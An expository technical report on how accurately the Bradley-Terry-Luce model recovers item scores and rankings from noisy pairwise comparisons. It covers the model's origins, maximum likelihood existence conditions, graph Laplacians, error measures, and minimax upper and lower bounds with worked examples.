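# Estimation error in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model: how well scores and rankings can be recovered from pairwise comparisons

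## What is being estimated from pairwise comparisons?

Rank aggregation is the task of combining many judgments into one ranking. Often each judgment concerns only two items: a taster prefers one yoghurt to another, a chess player beats an opponent, or a reader picks the better of two search results. Such comparisons are easy to collect but noisy. The same taster may choose differently tomorrow, and the outcomes may contradict one another. Some pairs may also never be compared. The Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model is one of the best-known statistical models for such data. It gives each item a hidden numerical score and makes the chance that one item beats another depend on the difference between their scores. Researchers have fitted it to chess results, wine tastings and journal citations, and AI developers use the same likelihood to train reward models, which give any answer a numerical score.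 The fitted scores are estimates, so it matters how far they may be from the true scores after a given number of comparisons.

Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, worked through a small example of the problem, an experiment in which tasters made 372 comparisons among four variations of one product. Nobody compared variations 3 and 4, and the other five pairs received between 54 and 140 comparisons each.

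| Product | Wins | Comparisons | Share won | Fitted strength | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 251 | 26% | 0.108 | −0.65 |
| 2 | 205 | 261 | 79% | 0.519 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 56 | 117 | 48% | 0.229 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 45 | 115 | 39% | 0.143 | −0.37 |

Product 1 has the second-highest number of wins because it was compared often, yet it lost to each of the others head to head (28 to 112, 15 to 39 and 23 to 34). Ranking by the share of comparisons won corrects the order here, but it would also fail if one item met mostly strong opponents. The BTL model accounts for both the number of comparisons and the strength of the opponents. It also predicts that product 3 would beat product 4 about 62 percent of the time, although the two were never compared.

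### The model and its origins

Write w_i for the score of item i. Under the BTL model,

```
P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(w_i - w_j)))
```

Equal scores make the comparison a coin toss. A lead of 1 gives a winning chance of 73 percent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. Many papers use strengths instead of scores, where the strength of an item is the exponential of its score, s_i = exp(w_i). The formula then becomes

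```
P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)
```

so the odds of a win are simply the ratio of the two strengths. For products 2 and 1 in the taste test the ratio is 0.519 to 0.108, or 4.8 to 1. The tasters' actual choices ran 4 to 1.

The model's substantive assumption is that odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, traced the derivation of the model from this assumption to I. J. Good in 1955 and collected more than a dozen other derivations. The assumption is strong because it leaves only d−1 free numbers for d items, whereas choosing a winning probability freely for every pair would take d(d−1)/2. In the taste test, three free numbers reproduced five observed win rates well enough that Bradley's test of fit gave no reason to doubt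 the model.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo first published the model in 1929, to rate chess players. Zermelo (2001), in *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (the English translation), started from the observation that counting wins works well when everyone plays everyone equally often but fails completely when a tournament is broken off early. He applied the method to the New York tournament of 1924. According to Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, the field then saw little work for about 25 years. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same formula in 1952, apparently without knowing of Zermelo's paper. Bradley had come to the subject by testing tastes and other sensations.

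The model's third name comes from R. Duncan Luce, who proposed an axiom in 1959 about choice from menus of any size. Let p_T(i) be the probability that a person picks item i from the full menu T. Under Luce's axiom, the probability of picking i from a smaller menu S is p_T(i) divided by the sum of p_T(k) over the items k in S. Removing items from the menu therefore doesn't change the odds between the remaining ones. If choice probabilities satisfy the axiom, each item can be assigned a strength, and the probabilities for a menu of two items follow the formula above.

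The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a closely related model in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* in 1927. Each item produces a normally distributed impression on the judge, who picks the item with the larger impression. In the simplest version, Case V, all impressions have the same spread, so the normal distribution function replaces the logistic one. In practice, the two fitted models are usually very similar.

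### Two items and a hundred comparisons

The usual way to estimate the scores is maximum likelihood: choose the scores that make the observed outcomes most probable. With independent outcomes, the logarithm of that probability is a sum with one term per comparison,

```
log-likelihood = sum over comparisons of  log [ 1 / (1 + exp(-(w_winner - w_loser))) ]
```

Setting its derivative with respect to each score to zero gives one equation per item: the number of wins that the fitted scores predict for the item must equal the number it actually had. In the taste test, Bradley's fitted scores predict 65.99 wins for product 1, which actually had 66. The difference is due to rounding.

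Suppose there are only two items and the first wins 60 of 100 comparisons. The equation gives it a winning chance of 0.6, so the estimated difference in scores is the log-odds, log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. The precision of this estimate depends on how sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak. Each comparison adds p(1−p) to the curvature, where p is the winning chance, so the total is 100 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 24. The standard error is 1/√24, or about 0.20. A 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from just above 0 to about 0.8, which corresponds to winning chances from 50 to 69 percent. The 100 comparisons are therefore barely enough to show that the first item is better, and halving the standard error would take four times as many.

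The score gap between two items is harder to estimate when one of them nearly always wins, because a predictable outcome carries little information about the size of the gap. If the first item had won 99 times out of 100, the estimate would be 4.6 with a standard error of 1.0, five times as large as before, since each comparison would add only 0.0099 to the curvature of the log-likelihood.

### What the outcomes can and cannot determine

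Only differences of scores enter the model. Adding 5 to every score changes no probability, so no amount of data can fix the overall level. The usual remedy is a convention, and here the scores sum to zero. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, pointed out a pleasant consequence: the strength of an item is then its odds of beating an average opponent, one with a score of zero. (The strengths in the table above follow Bradley's older convention and sum to 1. Rescaled to Newman's, product 2 has a strength of 2.5.)

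The unit of the scores is a convention as well. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2016) divided each difference in scores by a known noise scale σ before turning it into a probability, so a larger σ brings every probability closer to 1/2. Doubling all the scores and σ together leaves these probabilities unchanged. For simplicity, this report uses σ = 1, as in the formulas above, except where it weighs numerical ratings against comparisons and the noise in each matters.

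Differences between scores are not always recoverable either. The comparison graph has the items as its nodes and an edge between every two items that were compared, weighted by how often. If the graph splits into two separate pieces, adding the same amount to every score in one piece leaves the probability of every outcome unchanged. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, concluded that there is then no basis for rating an item in one piece against an item in the other. Two items without an edge between them can still be rated against each other if a path of comparisons connects them. Products 3 and 4 were never compared, but both were compared with products 1 and 2, so the difference between their scores can be worked out from their differences with either of those products.

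The maximum likelihood estimate may not exist even when the comparison graph is connected. If an item wins every match, its predicted number of wins is below its actual number at any finite score, because the model always leaves some chance of a loss. Raising its score therefore always improves the fit, and the estimate diverges to infinity. For an item that loses every match, the estimate diverges to minus infinity. The same problem arises with groups. Hunter showed that if the members of one group win every match against the rest, doubling all their strengths always raises the likelihood.

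In 1957 Lester Ford found that a finite, unique maximum likelihood estimate exists exactly when, for every division of the items into two non-empty groups, some item in the second group has beaten some item in the first at least once. Equivalently, if an arrow is drawn from winner to loser for every match, it must be possible to follow the arrows from any item to any other.

Bradley altered the taste test results to show how estimation can fail. In his version, products 2 and 3 always beat products 1 and 4, and the other results are unchanged. The estimated gap between the two groups is then infinite, but the differences within each group still have finite estimates, because product 2 beat product 3 in 46 of 63 comparisons and product 1 beat product 4 in 23 of 57.

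Ford's condition depends on the outcomes, so an experimenter can check it only after the results are in, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out. Failure is not rare in small samples. If two evenly matched items meet five times, one of them will win all five with probability 1/16. To address this, Newman puts a prior distribution on the scores, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average. Shah and colleagues instead assume that every true score lies between −B and B, where B is known. A best-fitting set of scores always exists within that range.

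### The Laplacian of the comparison graph

A single matrix, the Laplacian, records which pairs were compared and how often. Suppose there are three items, and let f12, f13 and f23 be the fractions of the n comparisons that went to each pair, so that they add up to 1. The Laplacian is

```
        [ f12 + f13     -f12         -f13     ]
L   =   [   -f12      f12 + f23      -f23     ]
        [   -f13        -f23       f13 + f23  ]
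```

Each diagonal entry of L is the fraction of comparisons that involve that item, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the fraction that compare that pair. The diagonal entries sum to 2 because every comparison involves two items. Each row sums to zero, which reflects that adding the same constant to every score leaves the win probabilities unchanged. Multiplying L by the number of comparisons, n, gives the unnormalised Laplacian, which holds counts instead of fractions.

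The matrix is useful because of what it does to a list of numbers v, one for each item:

```
v' L v  =  sum over pairs (j, k) of  f_jk (v_j - v_k)^2
```

The right-hand side is the squared difference between the entries of v for the two items compared, averaged over all comparisons. Its size relative to the sum of the squares of v depends on the eigenvalues of L. The smallest eigenvalue is always zero, because shifting all scores by the same amount leaves their differences unchanged. The second-smallest, the spectral gap, is zero exactly when the graph is disconnected, and it is small when the graph has a bottleneck. For three items with equal numbers of comparisons on all three pairs, the spectral gap is 1. If half the comparisons are between items 1 and 2 and the other half between items 2 and 3, it drops to 1/2, because items 1 and 3 are then compared only indirectly, through item 2.

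### Measures of error

Let e_i be the estimated score of item i minus its true score, with both sets of scores centred to sum to zero. Papers on the BTL model measure the overall size of these errors in several ways.

- The squared error is the sum of e_i² over all d items.
- The Laplacian error is e'Le, the squared error in a score difference averaged over the comparisons made. It suits someone who wants to predict new comparisons drawn from the same pairs in the same proportions.
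- The largest single error is the largest absolute value of any e_i. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, preferred the largest error in any difference of scores, which they bounded partly through effective resistance (the electrical resistance between two items when each comparison is a unit resistor). The largest error in a difference is never less than the largest single error and never more than twice as large.
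- Mistakes in order count the pairs that the estimated scores put the wrong way round. Some users care only about part of the order, such as which ten items come top.

These measures can give very different results. The table below shows five invented cases with 100 items, which make 4,950 pairs. In all but the first, every pair receives the same number of comparisons.

| What went wrong | Squared error | Laplacian error | Largest single error | Pairs in wrong order |
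|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two halves share 1 of 10,000 comparisons; one half is 1 too high, the other 1 too low | 100 | 0.0004 | 1 | up to 2,500 |
| One item is 1 too high, the rest very slightly too low | 1.01 | 0.02 | 1 | up to 99 |
| Half the items are 0.1 too high, half 0.1 too low | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.1 | up to 2,500 |
| True scores lie 0.001 apart and the estimates reverse them | 0.33 | 0.007 | 0.1 | 4,950 |
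| True scores spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the estimates double them | 34 | 0.69 | 1 | 0 |

In the first case, the estimated score differences are exact within each half and off by 2 between the halves. Only one comparison in 10,000 is between items from different halves, so this mistake adds little to the Laplacian error. If the second half is truly better by less than 2, the estimates put all 2,500 pairs between the halves in the wrong order. The next two cases have practically the same squared error, but in one of them a single item accounts for nearly all of it, which matters a lot if a user is about to choose that item.

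If the items' true scores are nearly equal, every estimated score can be within 0.1 of its true value while the ranking is completely reversed. The ranking can also be entirely correct when the estimated scores are far off.

A bound on one kind of error can also bound the others. If no item's score is off by more than m, then the squared error is at most d times m², the Laplacian error is at most 4m², and any two items whose true scores differ by more than 2m are ranked correctly. The squared error is also at most the Laplacian error divided by the spectral gap. When all pairs among 100 items are compared equally often, the gap is about 0.02, so the squared error is at most about 50 times the Laplacian error. In the first case of the table, the gap is at most 0.000004, so this factor is at least 250,000 and a small Laplacian error guarantees almost nothing about the squared error.

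### Minimax risk

Statisticians judge an estimation method by its worst case because one set of true scores is not enough to judge it. For example, a method that ignores the data and declares all items equal makes no error when the items happen to be equal. In the setup used by Shah and colleagues, the number of comparisons and the pairs being compared are fixed before any outcome is known. For a chosen measure of error, a method's worst-case error is its largest expected error over all permitted sets of scores. The minimax risk is the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve.

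Theorists can't compute the minimax risk by trying every method, so they bound it from above and below. An upper bound comes from analyzing one method, such as maximum likelihood. If that method's expected error is at most U whatever the true scores are, then the minimax risk is at most U, which gives a number of comparisons sufficient for a given accuracy. A lower bound shows that, for every possible method, some permitted set of scores makes the expected error at least a certain size. This gives a necessary number of comparisons. When the two bounds differ only by a constant factor as the numbers of items and comparisons grow, a better method can improve the constant but not the rate. Both bounds concern the worst case, so the error on easier sets of scores may be well below them.

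The score bound B limits the permitted set of scores, and so affects the minimax risk. If two items' scores differ by 20, the weaker item wins about twice in a billion matches, and if they differ by 40, it wins even less often. In either case, the stronger item almost certainly wins every one of 100 comparisons. Any method must give the same estimate for the same record, so its estimate is off by at least 10 for one of the two differences. With larger differences, this unavoidable error grows without limit, and Shah and colleagues proved that the minimax risk diverges when B may be arbitrarily large. With B = 1, no two scores differ by more than 2, so even the weakest item wins about 12 percent or more of its matches against the strongest.

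## How small an error does maximum likelihood guarantee?

Shah and colleagues proved two upper bounds on the expected error of maximum likelihood. Both assume that the true scores lie between −B and B, and both concern the estimate that fits best within that range:

```
expected Laplacian error   <=   C (ζ²/γ²) d / n

expected squared error     <=   C (ζ²/γ²) d / (n × spectral gap)
```

Here C is a constant whose value Shah and colleagues did not specify, while γ and ζ depend on B and on the curve that turns score differences into winning chances. The bound on the Laplacian error is the same for every connected comparison graph, and they also showed that no method can beat its d/n rate. The bound on the squared error is much weaker for a graph with a bottleneck. For any t of at least 1, the chance that an error exceeds t times a bound of the same form is at most e^(−t), so errors far above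 these levels are rare.

The constant γ measures how much a comparison reveals in the least favourable case. Formally, it is the smallest second derivative of minus the log of the winning chance, over all differences from −2B to 2B. In the BTL model this derivative is p(1−p), where p is the winning chance. It equals 1/4 for an even match and is smallest when an item with score B meets one with score −B, so

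```
γ  =  1 / (e^B + e^(-B))²
```

The constant ζ limits how strongly one surprising outcome can influence the estimate. It is the steepest slope of the winning-chance curve divided by p(1−p) at a difference of 2B, which equals 1/(4γ) in the BTL model. With B = 1, γ is 0.105 and ζ is 2.38. (The paper prints γ as 0.25 and ζ as 1.43, which do not follow from its definitions; 0.25 is the curvature of an even match.) The bounds on expected error in Shah and colleagues' 2015 preprint contain ζ/γ. The journal version has the square of that ratio, which is what their proof supports.

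### Deriving the bound for the BTL model

For the BTL model, a small change to their proof gives an explicit constant and removes ζ. Let ℓ(w) be the negative log-likelihood of the scores w, divided by n, and let ŵ be the estimate that minimises ℓ. Let w* be the true scores and e = ŵ − w* the error.

The estimate misses the truth because ℓ usually has a slope at the true scores. Call this slope g. Its entry for item i is

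```
g_i  =  (wins that the true scores predict for item i  -  its actual wins) / n
```

The mean of g is zero, although chance makes g non-zero in any one data set. Each outcome has variance p(1−p), which is at most 1/4. The n comparisons are independent, so the variances of their contributions to g add up, and the variance of v'g is at most v'Lv/(4n) for any direction v.

Curvature limits how far this slope can carry the estimate. In a direction v, the second derivative of ℓ is the average of p(1−p)(v_j − v_k)² over the comparisons made. Within the permitted range p(1−p) is never below γ, so the second derivative is at least γ v'Lv. It follows that ℓ lies on or above a parabola with that curvature:

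```
ℓ(ŵ)  >=  ℓ(w*) + g'e + (γ/2) e'Le
```

The estimate fits the data at least as well as the true scores do, so ℓ(ŵ) is no larger than ℓ(w*). Therefore

```
(γ/2) e'Le  <=  -g'e
```

The left side grows with the square of the error and the right side only in proportion to it, so a large error requires a large g. To make this precise, let L† be the pseudo-inverse of the Laplacian, the matrix that undoes L for vectors whose entries sum to zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that −g'e is at most the square root of g'L†g times the square root of e'Le. Substituting this and squaring gives

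```
e'Le  <=  (4/γ²) g'L†g
```

By the variance bound, the expected value of g'L†g is at most 1/(4n) times the trace of L†L. That trace is d−1, the number of scores left free once they must sum to zero. The result is

```
expected Laplacian error  <=  (d-1) / (γ² n)
```

The error bound doesn't depend on the graph because L appears both in the noise and in the measure of error. If two items are rarely compared, the difference between their scores may be uncertain, but the Laplacian error gives that difference little weight.

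Since the squared error is at most the Laplacian error divided by the spectral gap,

```
expected squared error  <=  (d-1) / (γ² n × spectral gap)
```

When all pairs are compared equally often, the spectral gap is 2/(d−1) and the bound becomes (d−1)²/(2γ²n). Doubling the number of items then requires about four times as many comparisons for the same total error. Shah and colleagues checked this scaling in simulations of the Thurstone model with 8, 16, 32 and 64 items. When they multiplied the squared error by n/d², the results for all four numbers of items converged to the same curve.

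The explicit bound also grows more slowly with B than the general theorem's, because in the BTL model its factor 1/γ² grows like e^(4B), while the general theorem's ζ²/γ² grows like e^(8B). The improvement relies on a special property of the logistic curve. Each comparison contributes the outcome minus its probability to the gradient of the log-likelihood, and that difference never exceeds 1 in size, however lopsided the match.

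### Twenty items and 10,000 comparisons

Suppose 20 items take part in 10,000 comparisons, spread evenly over all 190 pairs, and B = 1. Then 1/γ² is about 91, and the expected Laplacian error is at most 19 × 91/10,000, or 0.17. The spectral gap is 2/19, so the expected squared error is at most 1.64. Over 20 items, this is a root-mean-square error of 0.29 per score, on a scale from −1 to 1. The guarantee is informative, since declaring all items equal could produce a squared error as large as 20.

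Classical large-sample theory gives a much smaller figure. As the number of comparisons grows for a fixed list of items, the covariance of the estimated scores approaches the inverse of the log-likelihood's total curvature. If all the scores are equal, each comparison contributes a curvature of 1/4, and the squared error is about 4(d−1)²/(2n) = 0.072, or a typical error of 0.06 per score. The guarantee is 22.7 times as large.

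A factor of 5.7 in this ratio arises because the proof allows for a worst-case curvature of 0.105. Equal items give a curvature of 0.25, and (0.25/0.105)² ≈ 5.7.

The remaining factor of 4 is an artefact of the proof, produced when the 1/2 in the parabola is inverted and squared. (Shah and colleagues leave out this 1/2 in their proof, but their constant C can absorb it.) Comparing slopes instead of heights avoids this factor. Moving from ŵ towards w* cannot improve the fit, so the slope of ℓ at ŵ in the direction e is zero or negative. The slope in the same direction is g'e at w*, and it rises by at least γ e'Le between w* and ŵ. Hence γ e'Le is at most −g'e, with no 1/2, and the guarantee falls from 1.64 to 0.41.

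The large-sample figure is not a guarantee, because classical theory does not specify how large a sample must be before its approximation holds (Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada, 2024, *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*). For a root-mean-square error of 0.1 per score, the bound of (d−1)/(γ²n × spectral gap) requires about 82,000 comparisons, while the large-sample formula for equal items gives an estimate of 3,600.

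### How the guarantee depends on the score bound

The guarantee weakens quickly as B grows. The table uses the same 20 items and 10,000 comparisons. Its last column gives the large-sample error for one hard case, in which half the items have score B and the other half −B.

| B | Weakest item's chance against strongest | 1/γ² | Guaranteed squared error | Worst error from declaring all items equal | Large-sample error, half at B and half at −B |
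|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 26 | 0.47 | 5 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 12% | 91 | 1.64 | 20 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 3,200 | 58 | 80 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.25% | 164,000 | 2,970 | 180 | 0.52 |

At B = 3 the guarantee is useless, because it bounds the squared error by 2,970 when any estimate within the permitted range is off by at most 720. Even the version of the proof that saves a factor of 4 gives a bound of 742. In the half-and-half case, the large-sample error is only about 0.5.

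Much of this discrepancy arises because the proof combines the variance of an even match with the curvature of the most lopsided one, and no match has both. In the BTL model, the variance of an outcome and the curvature it adds at the true scores both equal p(1−p), so the matches with the noisiest outcomes are also the most informative. Large-sample theory uses the actual value for both, and the error it predicts grows at most like 1/γ, not 1/γ². A finite-sample proof can't simply do the same, because it needs a lower limit on the curvature all the way from the true scores to the estimate, and the estimate's location isn't known in advance.

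Some growth with B is unavoidable. With only two items, scored B and −B, the large-sample squared error in their estimated difference is 1/(γn). At B = 3 this is 405/n, about a hundred times the value for equal items. Other methods may still have better guarantees than the one above. In *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019) proposed an estimator whose guarantee depends less on how unequal the items are, once each compared pair has met often enough.

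Without a bound on the scores, the worst-case error diverges for every method, because widely different scores can produce the same record of wins. To prove this for the expected error, Shah and colleagues considered the event that the better item wins every comparison. The probability of this event is at least 1/2^n however large the true scores are, while the error when it occurs grows without limit. The argument applies to both the squared error and the Laplacian error.

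### Estimation without a known score bound

Analysts rarely know B, and many simply maximise the likelihood over all scores. Zermelo's algorithm does this by repeatedly updating the strengths s_i:

```
new s_i  =  (wins of item i) / [ sum over opponents j of  n_ij / (s_i + s_j) ]
```

where n_ij is the number of comparisons between i and j. If Ford's condition holds, so that no group of items won every match against the rest, the algorithm converges to the maximum from any positive starting values. It can be slow, and Newman proposed a faster variant. Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, showed that the variant may fail to converge if it updates all strengths at once, so it should update them one at a time. If the resulting scores all lie between −B and B, they are also the best-fitting scores within that range.

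If the estimated scores are not restricted to a range, the expected error is infinite, because there is always some chance that an item wins all its matches and gets an infinite score. A useful guarantee must instead be that the estimate exists and is accurate with high probability. In *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, Heejong Bong and Alessandro Rinaldo proved such guarantees for arbitrary comparison graphs.

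Bong and Rinaldo prove their existence result by counting the matches that each group of items is expected to lose to the rest. If a group's expected number of losses under the true scores is m, the chance that it loses none is at most e^(−m). Adding these chances over all groups bounds the probability that Ford's condition fails. To control every group at once, they use the Fisher information matrix, which is the Laplacian with the weight of each pair multiplied by p(1−p). If the second-smallest eigenvalue of this matrix is at least 2 log(d)/n, Ford's condition fails with probability at most 2/√d.

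In the example with 20 items, the required value is 0.0006. At B = 1 the eigenvalue is at least 0.011, so the result applies. Its upper limit on the probability of failure, 2/√20 or 45 percent, is very cautious. Each item plays 1,000 matches and has at least a 12 percent chance of losing each one, so an unbeaten record is practically impossible. At B = 3 the eigenvalue may be as low as 0.00026, so the result no longer guarantees that the estimate exists, though it probably does. If half the items have score 3 and half −3, the expected number of upsets in the 5,263 matches between the halves is 13, and the chance of no upsets is about two in a million.

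Bong and Rinaldo also bounded the error of the unrestricted estimate, under a somewhat stricter condition on the same eigenvalue. The log-likelihood flattens out far from the true scores, so no single curvature constant covers every possible estimate. They therefore measured the error on a scale that behaves like the squared error for small errors but grows only linearly for large ones. For small errors, their bound depends on d, n and the graph in the same way as Shah and colleagues' bound.

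Bong and Rinaldo's bound depends on how lopsided the played matches are, not on the gap between the best and worst items. Suppose that scores run evenly from −3 to 3 and that each item meets only opponents within a tenth of the list above or below it. Compared items then differ by at most 0.6, and the factor in the bound on the squared error is about 19, leaving aside an unspecified constant. The corresponding factor in the explicit bound derived above is 1/γ², or about 164,000. Such a graph has a smaller spectral gap than one in which all pairs meet, which offsets part of the gain. In their simulations with 100 items and five comparisons per compared pair, the actual error rose with B far more slowly than e^(4B), and their bound followed the error more closely.

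Results for logistic regression support the same conclusion. The BTL model is the special case of logistic regression in which each comparison has a feature of +1 for one item, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest. Ford's condition then means that no set of coefficients separates the two outcomes perfectly. Chardon and colleagues report that, if one assumes only that the features rarely take extreme values, guarantees on prediction error must worsen exponentially with the size of the coefficients. With normally distributed features, they worsen only polynomially, because some observations always have nearly even odds and so remain informative even when the coefficients are large. Matches between neighbours in a ranking have the same effect.

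Han and colleagues note that, for a fixed list of items, the unrestricted estimate converges to the true scores if the graph is connected and the number of comparisons for every compared pair grows without limit. Their own 2026 result covers lists that grow with the data and does not require knowing B in advance. But it assumes that the gap between the best and worst items stays bounded, and the leading term of its guarantee for the squared error of a score difference still grows like e^(4B).

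## Why can no other method do much better?

A cleverer method than maximum likelihood might need far fewer comparisons. Shah and colleagues proved that, for the Laplacian error, it could save at most a constant factor. Once n is large enough, every method has some permitted set of true scores for which

```
expected Laplacian error  >=  (c/ζ) d / n
```

where c is a fixed positive number. The proof doesn't examine any particular method. It constructs many sets of scores that are far apart but produce nearly the same outcomes, so nobody could reliably work out from the outcomes which set is the true one.

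### Two candidates

Suppose two items meet 100 times, and the difference between their scores is known to be either 0 or 0.4. The first item's chance of winning each match is either 50 or about 60 percent, so it should win about 50 or about 60 matches, with a standard deviation of about 5 either way. The best rule is to guess 0.4 if the item wins at least 55 matches and 0 otherwise. This guess is wrong about 16 percent of the time, averaged over the two cases.

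Any estimate of the difference can be turned into such a guess by choosing the candidate closer to it. The guess is wrong only if the estimate is off by at least 0.2, so every method must be off by that much at least about 16 percent of the time. Its expected squared error is therefore at least 0.16 × 0.2² = 0.0064 for at least one of the candidates. Maximum likelihood has a large-sample squared error of 0.04 when the items are equal, so no method's worst-case squared error can be less than about a sixth of that.

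With four times as many comparisons, two candidate sets of scores half as far apart are equally hard to distinguish, so the lower bound on squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. This bound doesn't grow with the number of items, d, because two sets of scores are hard to tell apart only if their score differences are very similar. Proving a bound of d/n requires a number of candidates that grows exponentially with d.

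### Fano's inequality

Picking out one of 1,024 equally likely candidates takes ten yes-or-no answers, since each answer can at best halve the list. In general, it takes log M units of information to identify one of M candidates. Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, says how often a guess must fail if the data hold less information than that:

```
chance of a wrong guess  >=  1 - (I + log 2) / log M
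```

Here I is the information that the outcomes carry about which candidate is true. It is at most the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between two candidates. This divergence measures how easily outcomes produced by one candidate can be told from outcomes produced by another. For a single comparison that the first item wins with probability p under one candidate and q under the other, it is

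```
p log(p/q) + (1-p) log((1-p)/(1-q))
```

The divergences of independent comparisons add up. In the example with two items, each comparison contributes about 0.02 and all 100 contribute about 2.

Turning estimates into guesses, as before, then gives a lower bound on the error of every method:

```
minimax risk  >=  (separation² / 4) × [ 1 - (average divergence + log 2) / log M ]
```

where the separation is the smallest distance between any two candidates. (Shah and colleagues print 1/2 instead of 1/4, which affects only the constant.) The task is to find candidates that are numerous and well separated but have a small average divergence.

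### Constructing the candidates

Shah and colleagues start from a collection of lists of d zeros and ones. Every list begins with 0, and any two differ in at least 1 percent of their entries. One can build such a collection by choosing any list, crossing out all those that differ from it in too few places, choosing another from the remainder, and repeating. Each choice crosses out only a small fraction of the 2^(d−1) lists, so many can be chosen before none remain. This counting argument, known as the Gilbert–Varshamov bound, yields about e^(0.3d) lists, which is about 8 trillion for 100 items.

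Next, we turn each list into a set of scores. Each eigenvector of the Laplacian describes a way to change the scores. If the squares of the changes sum to 1, the eigenvalue λ is the squared change in the score difference between two compared items, averaged over the comparisons made. We call this average the squared Laplacian distance between the old scores and the new.

Each entry in a list corresponds to one eigenvector. If the entry is 1, Shah and colleagues multiply that eigenvector by a/√λ, where λ is its eigenvalue, and add it to the scores. Each eigenvector they add contributes a² to the squared Laplacian distance, whatever the graph. The first entry is always 0 because its eigenvector shifts all scores equally, which doesn't affect the outcome of any comparison.

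Take three items, with half the comparisons between items 1 and 2 and half between items 2 and 3. The two usable eigenvectors have eigenvalues 1/2 and 3/2, and the switches produce four candidates:

| Switches on | Scores of items 1, 2, 3 | Item 1 minus item 2 | Item 2 minus item 3 | Squared Laplacian distance from equal scores | Sum of squared scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
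| λ = 1/2 | a, 0, −a | a | a | a² | 2a² |
| λ = 3/2 | a/3, −2a/3, a/3 | a | −a | a² | 0.67a² |
| Both | 4a/3, −2a/3, −2a/3 | 2a | 0 | 2a² | 2.67a² |

Two candidates whose lists differ in m places have a squared Laplacian distance of ma². Since m is at least 0.01d, the candidates are well separated.

The candidates must also be hard to tell apart. Shah and colleagues proved that the divergence between two candidates, over all n comparisons, is at most nζ times their squared Laplacian distance. The BTL model allows a stronger bound. The log-likelihood of one comparison never has a curvature above 1/4, so the divergence for that comparison is at most one eighth of the squared change in the score difference. In the first example, this bound is 0.4²/8 = 0.02. Over all n comparisons, ζ can therefore be replaced with 1/8, whatever the value of B.

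A larger a increases the error from a wrong guess but also makes the candidates easier to distinguish. Shah and colleagues set a² = 0.01/(ζn), so the average divergence is at most 0.01d. Identifying the true candidate would take about 0.3d units of information, roughly thirty times as much. By Fano's inequality, with ten or more items any guess is wrong at least 73 percent of the time. The squared separation between candidates is at least 0.01da², which is proportional to d/(ζn), and this gives the stated bound. With fewer than ten items, three candidates are enough, because d then affects only the constant.

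### The lower bound for squared error

Let λ_2 ≤ λ_3 ≤ ... ≤ λ_d be the non-zero eigenvalues of the Laplacian, so that λ_2 is the spectral gap. Shah and colleagues' second theorem says that, for every method and some permitted set of true scores,

```
expected squared error  >=  (c/n) × the larger of these two quantities:

   d²
   the maximum, over d' from 2 to d, of  1/λ_m + ... + 1/λ_d'

(m is 0.99d' rounded up)
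```

The theorem omits ζ, although the proof divides by it here too. In the BTL model, the one-eighth bound on the divergence makes ζ unnecessary.

The first quantity, d², reflects a limit that holds whichever pairs are compared. The eigenvalues sum to 2, so they average about 2/d. To prove this part, Shah and colleagues leave out the rescaling by 1/√λ and move the scores equally far along each eigenvector. They assign the switches that differ most often between candidates to the smallest eigenvalues. The average squared Laplacian distance is then at most about 4/d times the largest squared distance between candidates. The candidates can therefore be further apart, by a factor of order d, before the outcomes distinguish them. *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (2021) obtains the d²/n rate by the same steps.

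The second quantity matters when the graph has a bottleneck, as the table above shows. The candidates with one switch on are equally far from equal scores in Laplacian distance, but the one with the smaller eigenvalue is three times as far in squared distance. That candidate raises item 1 and lowers item 3, which are never compared directly. To derive the second quantity, Shah and colleagues restore the rescaling and use only the switches for the smallest d' eigenvalues. Two candidates may differ in only 1 percent of these switches, possibly the ones that change the scores least, so the bound includes only the smallest 1 percent of the inverse eigenvalues. With d' = 2, the sum is 1/λ_2, so the squared error is always at least of order 1/(n × spectral gap).

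### The minimum number of comparisons

Both theorems require

```
n  >=  c (sum of the inverse non-zero eigenvalues) / (ζB²)
```

This condition keeps the candidates' scores between −B and B. With few comparisons, candidates can be far apart and still be hard to distinguish, and some would then have scores outside that range. Some such condition is unavoidable because declaring all items equal never produces a Laplacian error above 4B², so a lower bound proportional to d/n must fail when n is small enough.

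In the earlier example, with 20 items, all pairs compared equally often and B = 1, the sum is 180.5. The constant in the proof is 0.01, so a single comparison would satisfy the condition. If the 20 items form a chain, each compared only with its neighbours, the sum is about 1,260 and the condition requires six comparisons, which is fewer than the 19 needed to connect the chain.

The condition becomes restrictive for long lists, because the sum is at least d²/4 for any graph. For well-connected graphs and B = 1, the condition requires roughly 0.002d² comparisons. This exceeds d log d once there are more than about 4,000 items, so the theorems do not cover very sparse data on very long lists.

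### What "sharp" means

Shah and colleagues call their bounds sharp, meaning that the upper and lower bounds agree up to constant factors as d and n grow. For the Laplacian error, this holds on every connected graph, since both bounds are proportional to d/n.

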